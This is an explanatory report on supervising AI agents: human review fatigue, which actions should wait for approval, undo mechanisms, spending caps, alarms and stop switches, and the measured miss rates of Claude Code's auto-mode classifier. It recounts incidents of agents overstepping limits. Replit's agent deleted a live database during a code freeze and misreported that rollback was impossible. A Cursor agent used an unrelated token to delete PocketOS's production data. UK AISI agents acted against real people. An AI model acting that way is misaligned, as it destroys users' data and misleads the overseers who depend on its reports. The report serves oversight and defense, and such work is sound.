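Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r is the chance of catching a dangerous action. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, r drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays at that level.

For this reviewer, the safest policy was for the guard to send 64% of the actions for review, and 42% of the dangerous actions still got through. When the guard sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer had used up attention on harmless actions.

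Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data, and the curve leaves out the recovery real clerks get when they take breaks and go home. The reviewers were simulated, and the test set had only 125 actions, chosen to be hard and labelled by one person. About two-thirds of the actions counted as dangerous. The result shows that more review can be less safe if people tire in roughly the way Turan assumed, but a retailer can't use it to work out how many decisions to send to each clerk.

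The result depends on the guard as well as on fatigue. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so each additional review makes the system slightly safer. If the guard chose actions at random, sending all of them to the reviewer would be safest. Sending fewer helps only because the guard mostly leaves out harmless ones. Turan's result therefore doesn't support reviewing fewer actions when a company has no good way to rank them.

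Each of the refund desk's 42 clerks reads about 240 decisions a day. If Turan's curve with a capacity of 25 applied to them, which nobody has tested, they would catch an average of about 35% of errors over the day and miss 65 of the 100. Experiments haven't yet shown whether shorter queues help. In Yan's study, another group of 44 people saw only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven bad ones, because a model had allowed the rest. They blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, no better than the people who saw all 18, but 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

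### Michigan's unemployment-fraud findings

Laboratory tasks last minutes, and their mistakes harm nobody. MiDAS, a computer system that Michigan used to identify unemployment-benefit fraud and assess penalties, had real consequences, though it predates today's AI agents. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it decided some cases entirely by itself and referred others to an investigator, so the state's later review allows a comparison of the two groups.

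The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency re-examined 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person hadn't appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

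WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the state reversed about 44,000 findings in total, or 70%, and planned to refund $20.8 million. An often-repeated figure of 93% dates from when the state had reviewed only some of the automatic decisions. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) spread that figure widely. The state had stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and had trained staff decide them instead.

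The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, and they may have received the ones with stronger evidence, so we can't conclude from the figures that investigators cut the error rate by half. The review also covered only findings of fraud that stood, so it leaves out the people whom investigators cleared at the time.

The published numbers are consistent with almost any catch rate. If 85% of the computer's accusations were wrong in both groups, and investigators never cleared a guilty person, they must have caught about 86% of the false accusations to end up with 44% of the remaining findings wrong. But if the cases sent to investigators were stronger from the start, with 44% of them wrong, the investigators may have caught no false accusations.

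The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so the computer had often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own work, and it left out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved by appealing.

Even on the assumption most favourable to the investigators, nearly half of the accusations they let stand were false. A catch rate of 86% would be excellent at the refund desk, leaving 14 wrong decisions a day among 10,000. The same rate in Michigan would have left thousands of people with undeserved fraud penalties, because so many of the computer-generated accusations were wrong to begin with.

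## Choosing which actions must wait for a person

A clerk's check costs the retailer $1.50 whether the agent is about to credit a customer $10 or delete a year of order records. The retailer therefore gets more from its clerks if only the riskier actions wait for them. An action should wait if

chance the action is wrong × catch rate × loss that later repair cannot recover > cost of the check

With the refund desk's 1% error rate and a 70% catch rate, review breaks even when the loss from an error is $1.50 ÷ (0.01 × 0.7), or about $214.

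The loss from a mistaken refund can be much smaller than the sum the agent pays. Suppose the retailer also allows refunds by account credit and bank transfer. It can cancel a mistaken $400 credit the next day unless the customer has spent it. If one customer in five has, the average loss is $80, so the agent can issue credits without approval. If the retailer recovers only a quarter of the money it transfers by mistake, a mistaken $400 transfer loses $300 on average, so transfers of that size should wait for approval. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer can still pay it later, so it loses mostly goodwill.

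The break-even loss depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Chance the action is wrong | Break-even loss if clerks catch 70% | Break-even loss if clerks catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,143 | $5,000 |
| 1% | $214 | $500 |
| 5% | $43 | $100 |

The retailer should therefore use a separate error rate for each kind of action if it can. If the agent misjudges 5% of the cases that depend on a photograph, those cases should wait for a person once $43 is at stake. Checks also cost more than the clerk's time, because delays annoy customers and clerks sometimes stop correct payments. If the delay costs $1 per customer and wrongly stopped payments add an average of 20 cents per check, the break-even loss at the refund desk rises from $214 to $386.

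The rule is applied to one action at a time, so it leaves out how each extra check affects the others. Turan's simulated reviewer grew less reliable as the queue got longer, and real clerks may too. Suppose the retailer holds 200 bank transfers a day for approval, and each would lose $1,000 if it were wrong. At a 70% catch rate, the checks save $1,400 a day and cost $300. The retailer then considers also checking 2,000 payments a day with $250 at stake in each. That amount is above the break-even, and the extra checks would gain $500 a day if the catch rate stayed at 70%. But if the longer queue lowers the rate to 50%, the new checks cost $500 a day more than they save, and the clerks miss another $400 a day in bad transfers, leaving the retailer $900 a day worse off than before it added the payments.

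Rare actions that would be disastrous if wrong should wait for a person's approval, even if the reviewer is tired. If wrongly deleting the order records would cost $100,000 and 1% of proposed deletions are wrong, a clerk who catches only one in five of the wrong ones still saves an average of $200 per check.

### Degrees of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever is acting must be able to put that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Ordinary office actions tend to stop meeting these conditions as time passes:

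| Action | Soon afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a customer's record | Restore a saved copy. | The copy may have expired, or staff may have entered new data since. |
| Sending a payment | Cancel it before the bank sends it. | Ask the recipient to return it. |
| Sending an email | Cancel it while it is still in the outbox. | Send a correction. |
| Publishing a record | Take it down before anyone sees it. | Take it down, although readers may remember or have copied it. |

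Restoring an old copy can do damage. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved file recovered the original text but erased edits that somebody had made after the agent. A procedure that merged the two versions kept both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, undoing the agent's work by removing a table also removed a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent's work, so a simple comparison with the original would have missed the loss.

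Whoever decides which actions must wait for a person has to compare how long an action can be undone with how long it takes someone to notice a mistake. If the retailer can cancel a $400 payment for 48 hours, and notices 60% of its mistakes in that time, it loses $160 per mistake on average and can let the payment go through without waiting for a person. If it usually learns of mistakes from complaints that arrive a week later, it will rarely be able to cancel the payment in time.

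### Making actions easier to undo

The retailer can often change an action so that it no longer needs approval. With a hold period, for example, the agent grants a refund immediately but the payment system sends the money the next morning. Nobody has to read the decision, though every customer waits for the money. Soft deletion adds a similar delay for data by hiding a record at first and erasing it some days later. The agent can also work on a staging copy, a duplicate of the real system, so that people can inspect its changes before they go live.

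If none of these is possible, a compensating transaction, which is a second action that offsets the first, may repair most of the harm. For example, the retailer could credit a customer it charged twice. The idea dates back to at least 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem described the "saga" pattern for databases. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which sorts agents' actions by whether they can be rolled back, compares its scheme to that pattern.

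Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting language-model agents act first and undoing their mistakes later. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would carry it out. Their system, also called GoEX, runs the agent's action, shows the person the result and gives them the option to undo it.

To undo an action, a program needs storage for the earlier state and enough access to restore it. A program with full control of a database can save and restore earlier versions, but an email service may not let it do this. Patil and colleagues suggest that the program could keep its own copy of an email before deleting it. To avoid storing a version after every action, it could group related actions and save the state between groups.

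Some actions, such as sending an email, can no longer be undone after a while. For these, Patil and colleagues propose limiting the possible damage in advance. A user could let an assistant read email but not send it, or accept the risk that it sends a pizza to the wrong address but deny it access to the bank account.

Newer systems extend undo to longer tasks. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps information from the failed attempt so the agent can try something else. Restoring only the files would leave the agent with incorrect information about them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a run of steps as a single unit and passes on its effects only after validation.

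Rollback tools are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Most of the difficulty lies in reversing effects outside the agent's own system, such as payments and deletions, and the survey found even less work on this.

Software can also check whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a person write down which tools can reverse which others and how much each reversal loses. When the agent proposes an action, the program searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8.

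The researchers tried this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. On airline tasks, scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for four of the six models but fell for the two strongest. On retail tasks, those two models' scores each fell by more than 0.2, one of them from 0.455 to 0.213.

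These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the blocks may have been more useful than the scores suggest. But a customer-service agent has to take some irreversible actions, and the tested version refused them outright. An agent that handles refunds should instead send irreversible actions to a person, who can still approve them.

### Caps on many small actions

A $20 credit is far below the break-even of $214, so the rule lets every one run without approval. But suppose the agent misreads a promotion and, in one day, gives $20 each to 5,000 customers who aren't entitled to it. The retailer pays out $100,000, even though no single credit was large enough to need approval. A shared fault like this can raise the error rate for one kind of request from 1% to 100%.

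Actions also become harder to undo in bulk. A clerk who needs two minutes to cancel one credit needs about 167 hours to cancel 5,000, and customers keep spending the credits in the meantime. The retailer should therefore cap the number of actions and the total sum, even if each action is small and reversible. Patil and colleagues also propose limiting damage in advance, though they concentrate on restricting what an agent may access.

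An hourly cap on credits should reflect how much the retailer could bear to lose before somebody investigates. If credits come to $10,000 in a normal hour and $15,000 in a busy one, a cap of $20,000 leaves room for ordinary variation. The agent should stop at the cap until a person restarts it, because if the cap reset every hour, the retailer could lose another $20,000 each hour to the same fault. The payment system should count the total across all agents and accounts, since five agents with separate caps could together issue five times as much.

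Caps are a crude safeguard. The 200 wrong refusals a day from the misread 30-day deadline would never trigger the specification's cap of 4,000. A cap tight enough to catch those 200 would probably also stop the desk after Christmas, when many people return presents. The retailer would then need someone available to raise the cap.

### Two deleted databases

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app in July 2025 with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was to change the live system, and his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, by SaaStr's count.

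The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. He recovered the data anyway, but he might have lost it for good if he had believed the agent. A company needs to know how to restore its data without asking the agent, and should practise doing so before it relies on being able to undo the agent's actions.

A separate database for development is the control that would most clearly have prevented the loss. According to SaaStr, the app used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. The instruction to freeze changes was only text that the agent could ignore. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced automatic separation of the two databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

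PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, had a similar loss on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post written while the data was still missing. According to the post, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

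The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a delete command. Nine seconds later the live database was gone. The backups that PocketOS could see were on the same volume and were deleted too, so the newest copy it could restore was three months old. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Abdelwahab explains elsewhere that, by default, Railway's software now marks the volume and schedules its deletion for later.

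Railway also kept separate disaster backups and recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane announced the recovery on Monday, April 27, too late to prevent disruption over the weekend. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

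A 48-hour hold would have been enough, because Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway's executives within ten minutes. A token with narrower powers would also have stopped the agent. PocketOS had created this token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to particular operations or resources. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project, but acknowledged that its screens hadn't made the choice obvious.

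Approval might have worked less well than the hold, which doesn't require anyone to recognise the danger beforehand. Crane wants destructive commands to need a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and someone who knew that the agent was working in staging could easily have made the same wrong guess and approved it. To prevent that, the confirmation would have needed to name the live database and show what depended on it.

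Other losses may be harder to repair. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server, destroying months of work and leaving the show unable to air. If that server held the only copy, holding the deletion for a person's approval or keeping a backup would have helped far more than anything people did afterwards.

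### Checkpoints in long tasks

A refund takes a few steps, but planning a trip or editing a set of pictures may take an agent thirty, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets ten in a row right only 35% of the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out at which steps a person should check the agent's work so that the task is finished correctly in the least time.

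They first watched eight people use agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked through the steps until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model turns this routine into a formula. If the person has verified step i and will next check after step j, the expected time to finish is

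T(i, j) = C + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j) + Σ P(first error is at step m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j. C is the time to confirm the result at step j. D, F and R apply if there is an error. D is the time to inspect the steps up to m, F is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards with the best choice of later checks, and is zero once the person has confirmed the final step. A program starts at the end of the task and works backwards, finding the best next check from each point.

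In the paper's example, the agent takes five steps, with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Under the published schedule, someone who has verified step 1 next checks after step 2, after step 3 and at the end. The schedule has more checks early on, where the agent is less reliable.

The formula as printed seems to yield fewer checks than that. After a verified step 2, an extra check at step 3 adds 0.9 units on average and saves only 0.45. The best place for the first check is after step 2, where the expected total, calculated from the start, is 7.5 units, compared with 9.5 if the first check comes at the end. (Both totals leave out F, because people have to explain corrections wherever the checks fall.) The example is useful for understanding the method, but not as a schedule to copy.

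Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

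Intermediate checks saved about 29% of people's time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made them 4.5% slower when it came late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the experiment measures how much time checks save when something has gone wrong. If an agent made mistakes on only one task in a hundred, people would do many more checks that find nothing. The main experiment didn't test checking every step, so the comparison provides little evidence about that approach.

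The more serious limitation for oversight is that the model minimises time rather than harm, and assumes the agent can redo a wrong step. If step 4 sends a confidential file to a stranger, the model might still place the check after step 5 because that is faster on average. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work. Until someone has tested that, it would be sensible to put a check before every irreversible step and use the model to place any others.

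### Judging impact beforehand

Companies that sell tools for agents tend to favour requiring approval only for high-impact actions. AWS argues that people start rubber-stamping when every action is sent to them, but that an agent has unlimited autonomy if none are. It suggests letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action.

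Under those tiers, every decision at the refund desk would still wait for a person, since each one sends an email and many send money. The retailer could give small refunds a narrow standing approval and use the break-even calculation to set the limit.

Railway relies more on undo than on approval, though its own agent also holds destructive changes for a person to review. Abdelwahab summarises its approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

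This assumes that someone can tell beforehand which actions are high-impact. Waghmare and Sufi's work suggests that even specialists find this hard. They drafted ratings for 536 agent tools on a five-level scale, from harmless reading to irreversible effects. When Sufi reviewed a sample, only 75 of the 148 review ratings matched the draft, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. An AI had proposed most of the review ratings, so the figure doesn't measure how often two independent experts would agree. Some of the differences came from questions that any company would face, such as whether a change that incidentally notifies someone counts as disclosure.

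The high-impact category may also be too large to save much work. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, the draft put 115 in the top level. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their system would have required approval 1,904 times. A simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required it 1,895 times.

Their system would have stopped more attacks than the simple rule, because it also considered what the agent had done earlier. For example, sending a message is riskier once the agent has read private data. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 recorded attacks. The system would have held that action for approval in all 29, and the simple rule would have done so in 18. The system would have caught the other 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way for data to leak.

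Agents are not reliable judges of impact either. Guo and colleagues found that agents often carry on past critical decisions and ask for unnecessary confirmation elsewhere. They trained models to predict when a person would step in, which improved accuracy by more than 60% over untrained models. Users rated the resulting agents 36.8% more useful. But people also step in over minor preferences and don't step in when they miss a danger, so these predictions are a poor substitute for an estimate of harm.

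AWS recommends using fixed rules for the final classification, because text in a request could mislead a language model into calling it low-risk. A customer's letter might say that the manager has already approved a $5,000 transfer, but a rule based only on the amount and the account would still stop the payment. Fixed rules can't cover every harmful action, so Waghmare and Sufi give any unrecognised tool the highest risk rating. This default is reasonable because an unnecessary check costs $1.50 and a missed deletion could cost $100,000. If unfamiliar actions are common, however, the extra checks will fill the queue and lower the catch rate.

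The retailer can avoid some of these judgements by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent writes its own emails, one might tell somebody else a customer's medical reason for returning a product, and no rule based on refund size would catch it. If the agent can only choose among fixed messages, and the order system fills in the name, address and amount, the worst likely email is one that gives the wrong reason for a refusal. The retailer can correct that later, so those emails don't need to wait for a person.

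## Setting up monitoring that can stop the agent

Most of the refund desk's actions fall below the break-even and take effect before anyone reads them. The retailer still has to find out when they go wrong, and it can use three layers of monitoring:

| Layer | At the refund desk | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on single actions | Software compares each payment with the order, the limits and the list of blocked accounts. | One action | Wrong decisions that break no rule |
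| Alarms on totals | Software tracks the refusal rate, the sum paid out and the number of complaints. | The agent, if an alarm can pause it | Scattered errors that hardly change the totals |
| A person who can halt the run | Someone on duty investigates alarms. | All or part of the agent's work | Problems that no alarm or complaint brings up |

A shared fault keeps producing wrong outputs until someone stops it, so the damage depends on speed:

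wrong outputs = output rate × share affected × (time to notice + time to stop)

The desk makes about 417 decisions an hour, so a fault that makes 5% of them wrong produces about 21 wrong decisions an hour. The retailer will have about 83 wrong decisions if it takes four hours to notice and stop the fault, and about 5,000 if it takes ten days.

The formula also shows which improvements are worth making. If the retailer takes ten days to notice a fault and ten minutes to stop the agent, a better alarm could prevent thousands of wrong decisions, while a faster stop button would prevent three or four at most.

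### Alarms on totals

An alarm has to measure something narrow enough for a fault to stand out. The misread 30-day deadline, for example, causes 200 wrong refusals a day. If the desk normally refuses 1,700 to 2,300 requests a day, depending on the weekday and season, another 200 will often look like ordinary variation.

But suppose only 150 of the normal refusals are for late returns, and the fault raises that number to 350. Over four hours the retailer would expect about 25 refusals for lateness and see about 58, which is far too many to be chance. An alarm on late-return refusals alone could therefore go off after about 33 wrong refusals.

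Tracking more totals brings more false alarms. If the retailer checks 50 totals every hour, and each has one chance in 1,000 of crossing its threshold by luck, somebody has to look into a false alarm about once a day. With 1,000 totals there would be 24 a day, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

An alarm for sudden changes also misses a fault that was there from the first day, because the software treats the faulty numbers as normal. The retailer can avoid this by basing the thresholds on the decisions its clerks made before the agent took over.

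Complaints are a slower signal. If one in ten wrongly refused customers complains, on average three days later, the retailer will have refused about 600 people by the time complaints reach their full rate of 20 a day. Customers rarely report receiving money they weren't owed, so the retailer has to rely on the sums its payment system records to detect overpayments.

### Someone with the power to stop the agent

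An alarm is useless if nobody responds to it. In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital didn't act on automatic warnings. If an alarm goes off at the refund desk at 2 a.m. and the person responsible arrives at 9 a.m., the 5% fault causes another 146 wrong decisions. The payment system could instead pause the agent when nobody answers within half an hour, which would limit the additional wrong decisions to about ten.

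A false alarm would then delay about 417 decisions for each hour of the pause. The delay does little harm for refunds, but a hospital whose agent routes urgent messages would need people on duty all night. The retailer can also pause only part of the work. If the alarm concerns late returns, the system can send those requests to clerks while the agent handles the rest.

Whoever is on duty should be allowed to stop the agent without finding a manager first. The stop switch has to act on the payment system or the agent's access, because an agent can ignore a written instruction to stop, as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze.

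Organisations that work with the most advanced agents have had to use such powers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, so it paused access and used the failures to build new tests. In November it introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

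The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened internet access, reconsidered the design of the tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations. It could already stop the agents before these changes, but without real-time monitoring it took longer to learn that it needed to.

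### How Claude Code's auto mode checks actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, in which software decides the requests that users had nearly always approved. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

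Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers and sends only the last to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions covered by a narrow rule that the user set earlier. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
2. Changes to files inside the user's project also run immediately, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which records each version of a file.
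3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again, reasons at length, and either confirms the block or lets the action through. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check runs only occasionally.

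When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without circumventing the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode hands control to the user. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the program ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. This prevents a plausible excuse from the agent, or a hostile instruction on a web page, from influencing the classifier's decision. A separate program scans incoming text for such instructions and warns the agent. But the classifier sometimes lacks a relevant fact. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

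Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, which made it worse at catching actions that went too far. When given only the proposed actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

A refund desk couldn't fully copy Anthropic's choice to withhold outside text from its classifier, because a checker has to read the customer's letter to judge whether the customer deserves a refund. The retailer could withhold the letter from the program that enforces payment limits and let a different program read it to look for mistaken decisions.

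Auto mode should block patterns such as an agent searching for other credentials after a login error. The agent at PocketOS did this shortly before it deleted the live database.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

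| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also misses more of the dangerous actions. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is fairly precise because it comes from 10,000 actions. The miss rate of 17% is less precise because it comes from 52 cases, of which about nine were missed, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the unnoticed actions are harder to catch, the true miss rate could be outside that interval.

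Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most alarms can be false because harmful actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 actions include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier catches 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400, so only about one alarm in six is real.

| Harmful actions | Caught, per 100,000 actions | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
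|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly changes this result. The share of alarms that are real would be 19% if the miss rate were 9%, and 15% if it were 30%. The false-alarm rate has a much larger effect. With the first stage alone, only about one alarm in 90 would be real.

If the refund desk had a checker with the same error rates, and one decision in 1,000 was harmful, it would raise about 48 alarms a day, of which about eight would be real. At two minutes each, a clerk could read all 48 in just over an hour and a half. Because about one in six of these cases would be harmful, the clerk should be less likely to overlook a harmful one than when reading all 10,000 decisions, where they are rare.

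Auto mode spares people even this work in most cases, since the agent usually finds another way after a block. Cursor has a similar gate, which blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. These figures measure how often the gate blocks actions and interrupts users, and a company still has to check separately how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

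### Misjudged permission

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" proposed code changes, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier treats the vague request as permission.

Telling a permission checker explicitly what the user has authorised seems to help it a great deal. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Qwen Code. The researchers gave each checker the same recorded actions twice, the second time with a statement of what the user had authorised.

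| Product | Unauthorised actions tested | Missed without the statement | Missed with it | Authorised actions blocked without the statement | Blocked with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The samples are small, but the improvements are large, and both kinds of error fell. When the researchers instead sent the original requests to a stronger model from the same company, Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions as before. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and the product blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In one set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code blocked 134, up from 23. More information about the files and systems involved didn't reduce misses overall either.

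The refund desk's specification already includes such a statement, so the time the retailer spends agreeing on the task also improves its monitoring, as long as the checker gets the actual text.

Auto mode's miss rate ranges from 5.7% for artificial data leaks to 67% for unauthorised actions in the outside test. Changes to the product may explain some of the difference, but the test cases clearly matter. A retailer that buys a checker should test it on its own bad refunds, because a miss rate measured on leaked passwords is little help in predicting how often the checker will miss a refund for a worn coat.

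### Classifier or careful human approval

According to Anthropic's original account, auto mode is a large improvement for users who would otherwise let the agent run without any checks. For someone who carefully reads every request, Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression", because the classifier will sometimes be wrong where that person would have been right. Anthropic doesn't consider auto mode a replacement for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure, and it repeated that advice when it made the mode the default.

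Few users seem to be that careful. For its August announcement, Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier wrongly allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

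The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, so they probably had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live database. The experiment shows that casual approval is worse than the classifier, but it doesn't measure how well careful approval works.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference might not be due to the approval method, because a model graded the harm and people may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more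 independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

### How users monitor in practice

People who use agents a lot tend to move from approval to monitoring on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code before auto mode was a default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, usually less than a minute.

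Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve each action have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The company argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action.

The study doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors, because it counts interruptions but not the errors people missed. Many interruptions had nothing to do with errors. In 32% of a sample of 500,000, people gave the agent missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases people already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

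If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. They would have caught at most 30% of mistakes this way if one turn in ten contained a mistake, but they might have caught nearly all of them if only one turn in 30 did.

The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action. And someone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months is an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

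Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before releasing it. A refund clerk can't test a refusal that way. The retailer's staff might learn to trust the agent as quickly as programmers do, but they would have less chance to find out if that trust was misplaced.

Agents can also hand control back to people. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps when the agent is unsure, but the agent with the wrong 30-day deadline is sure of it and won't ask.

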